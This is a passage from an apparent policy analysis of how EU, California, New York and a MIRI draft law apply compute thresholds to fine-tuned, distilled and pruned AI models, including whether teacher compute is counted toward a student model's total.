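The outcome changes if the student starts from a pruned copy of its teacher, as Nvidia's Minitron models do:

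| Step | EU | California and New York | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Presumed systemic risk | Not covered | Banned if new |
| Fine-tuning, 10^23 FLOP | No new provider | Not covered | Needs approval |
| Student from random weights, 10^24 FLOP | Basic duties | Not covered | Needs approval |
| Student from a pruned copy, 10^24 FLOP | Probably no new provider | Not covered | Banned |

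MIRI's draft would ban the pruned student because it was made by training an existing model with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the limit. In the EU, the second company could have fewer duties than if it had trained the student from random weights. If the Commission regards the student as a modified version of the original model, the company has added less than 4% to the original's training compute and isn't the provider, even though the total compute used to make the student, including the original's training, is above 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

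### Does reuse make compute thresholds pointless?

The main objection is that a small amount of further training can change a model a great deal. MIRI says that compute tracks capability only roughly, citing papers by Hooker and by Heim and Koessler, and that it is uncertain how much post-training adds, citing Hooker. For example, if another company had made R1 from V3, the further training would have fallen below the EU's one-third threshold, even though R1 scored twice as high as V3 in competition mathematics.

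The EU expects the original provider to have considered the risk already. The European Commission justifies the one-third rule partly by arguing that the provider can't reasonably foresee the effects of larger modifications, which implies that it can foresee those of smaller ones. That assumption is plausible for ordinary fine-tuning but less convincing for open weights, where the provider doesn't know who will train the model or on what, and can't withdraw it afterwards.

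Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination. Such a filter doesn't have to measure risk accurately, but regulators still need a way to catch risky models that fall below it. In the EU, the Commission can designate such models on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. California's legislature would first have to change the definition.

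Regulators could also count the teacher's compute toward the student's total. That would cover many distilled models, including harmless ones. A student with a billion parameters that learned from GPT-6 Astra would be counted at more than 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, even though it couldn't do much. The student's developer also usually doesn't know how much compute it took to train a closed teacher. Outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of ten or more, whereas the EU asks for estimates accurate to within 30%.

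The distillation clause in New York's original law, as A&O Shearman describes it, is a better model for such a rule because it depended on whether the student had similar capabilities to its teacher. The teacher already exists, so a regulator can test the student against it, and the usual problem of not knowing a model's capabilities before training is smaller. But the regulator would also have to know which teacher the student learned from. A developer that trained on a rival's outputs without permission has good reason to hide the source, and the best evidence is in the rival's usage logs.
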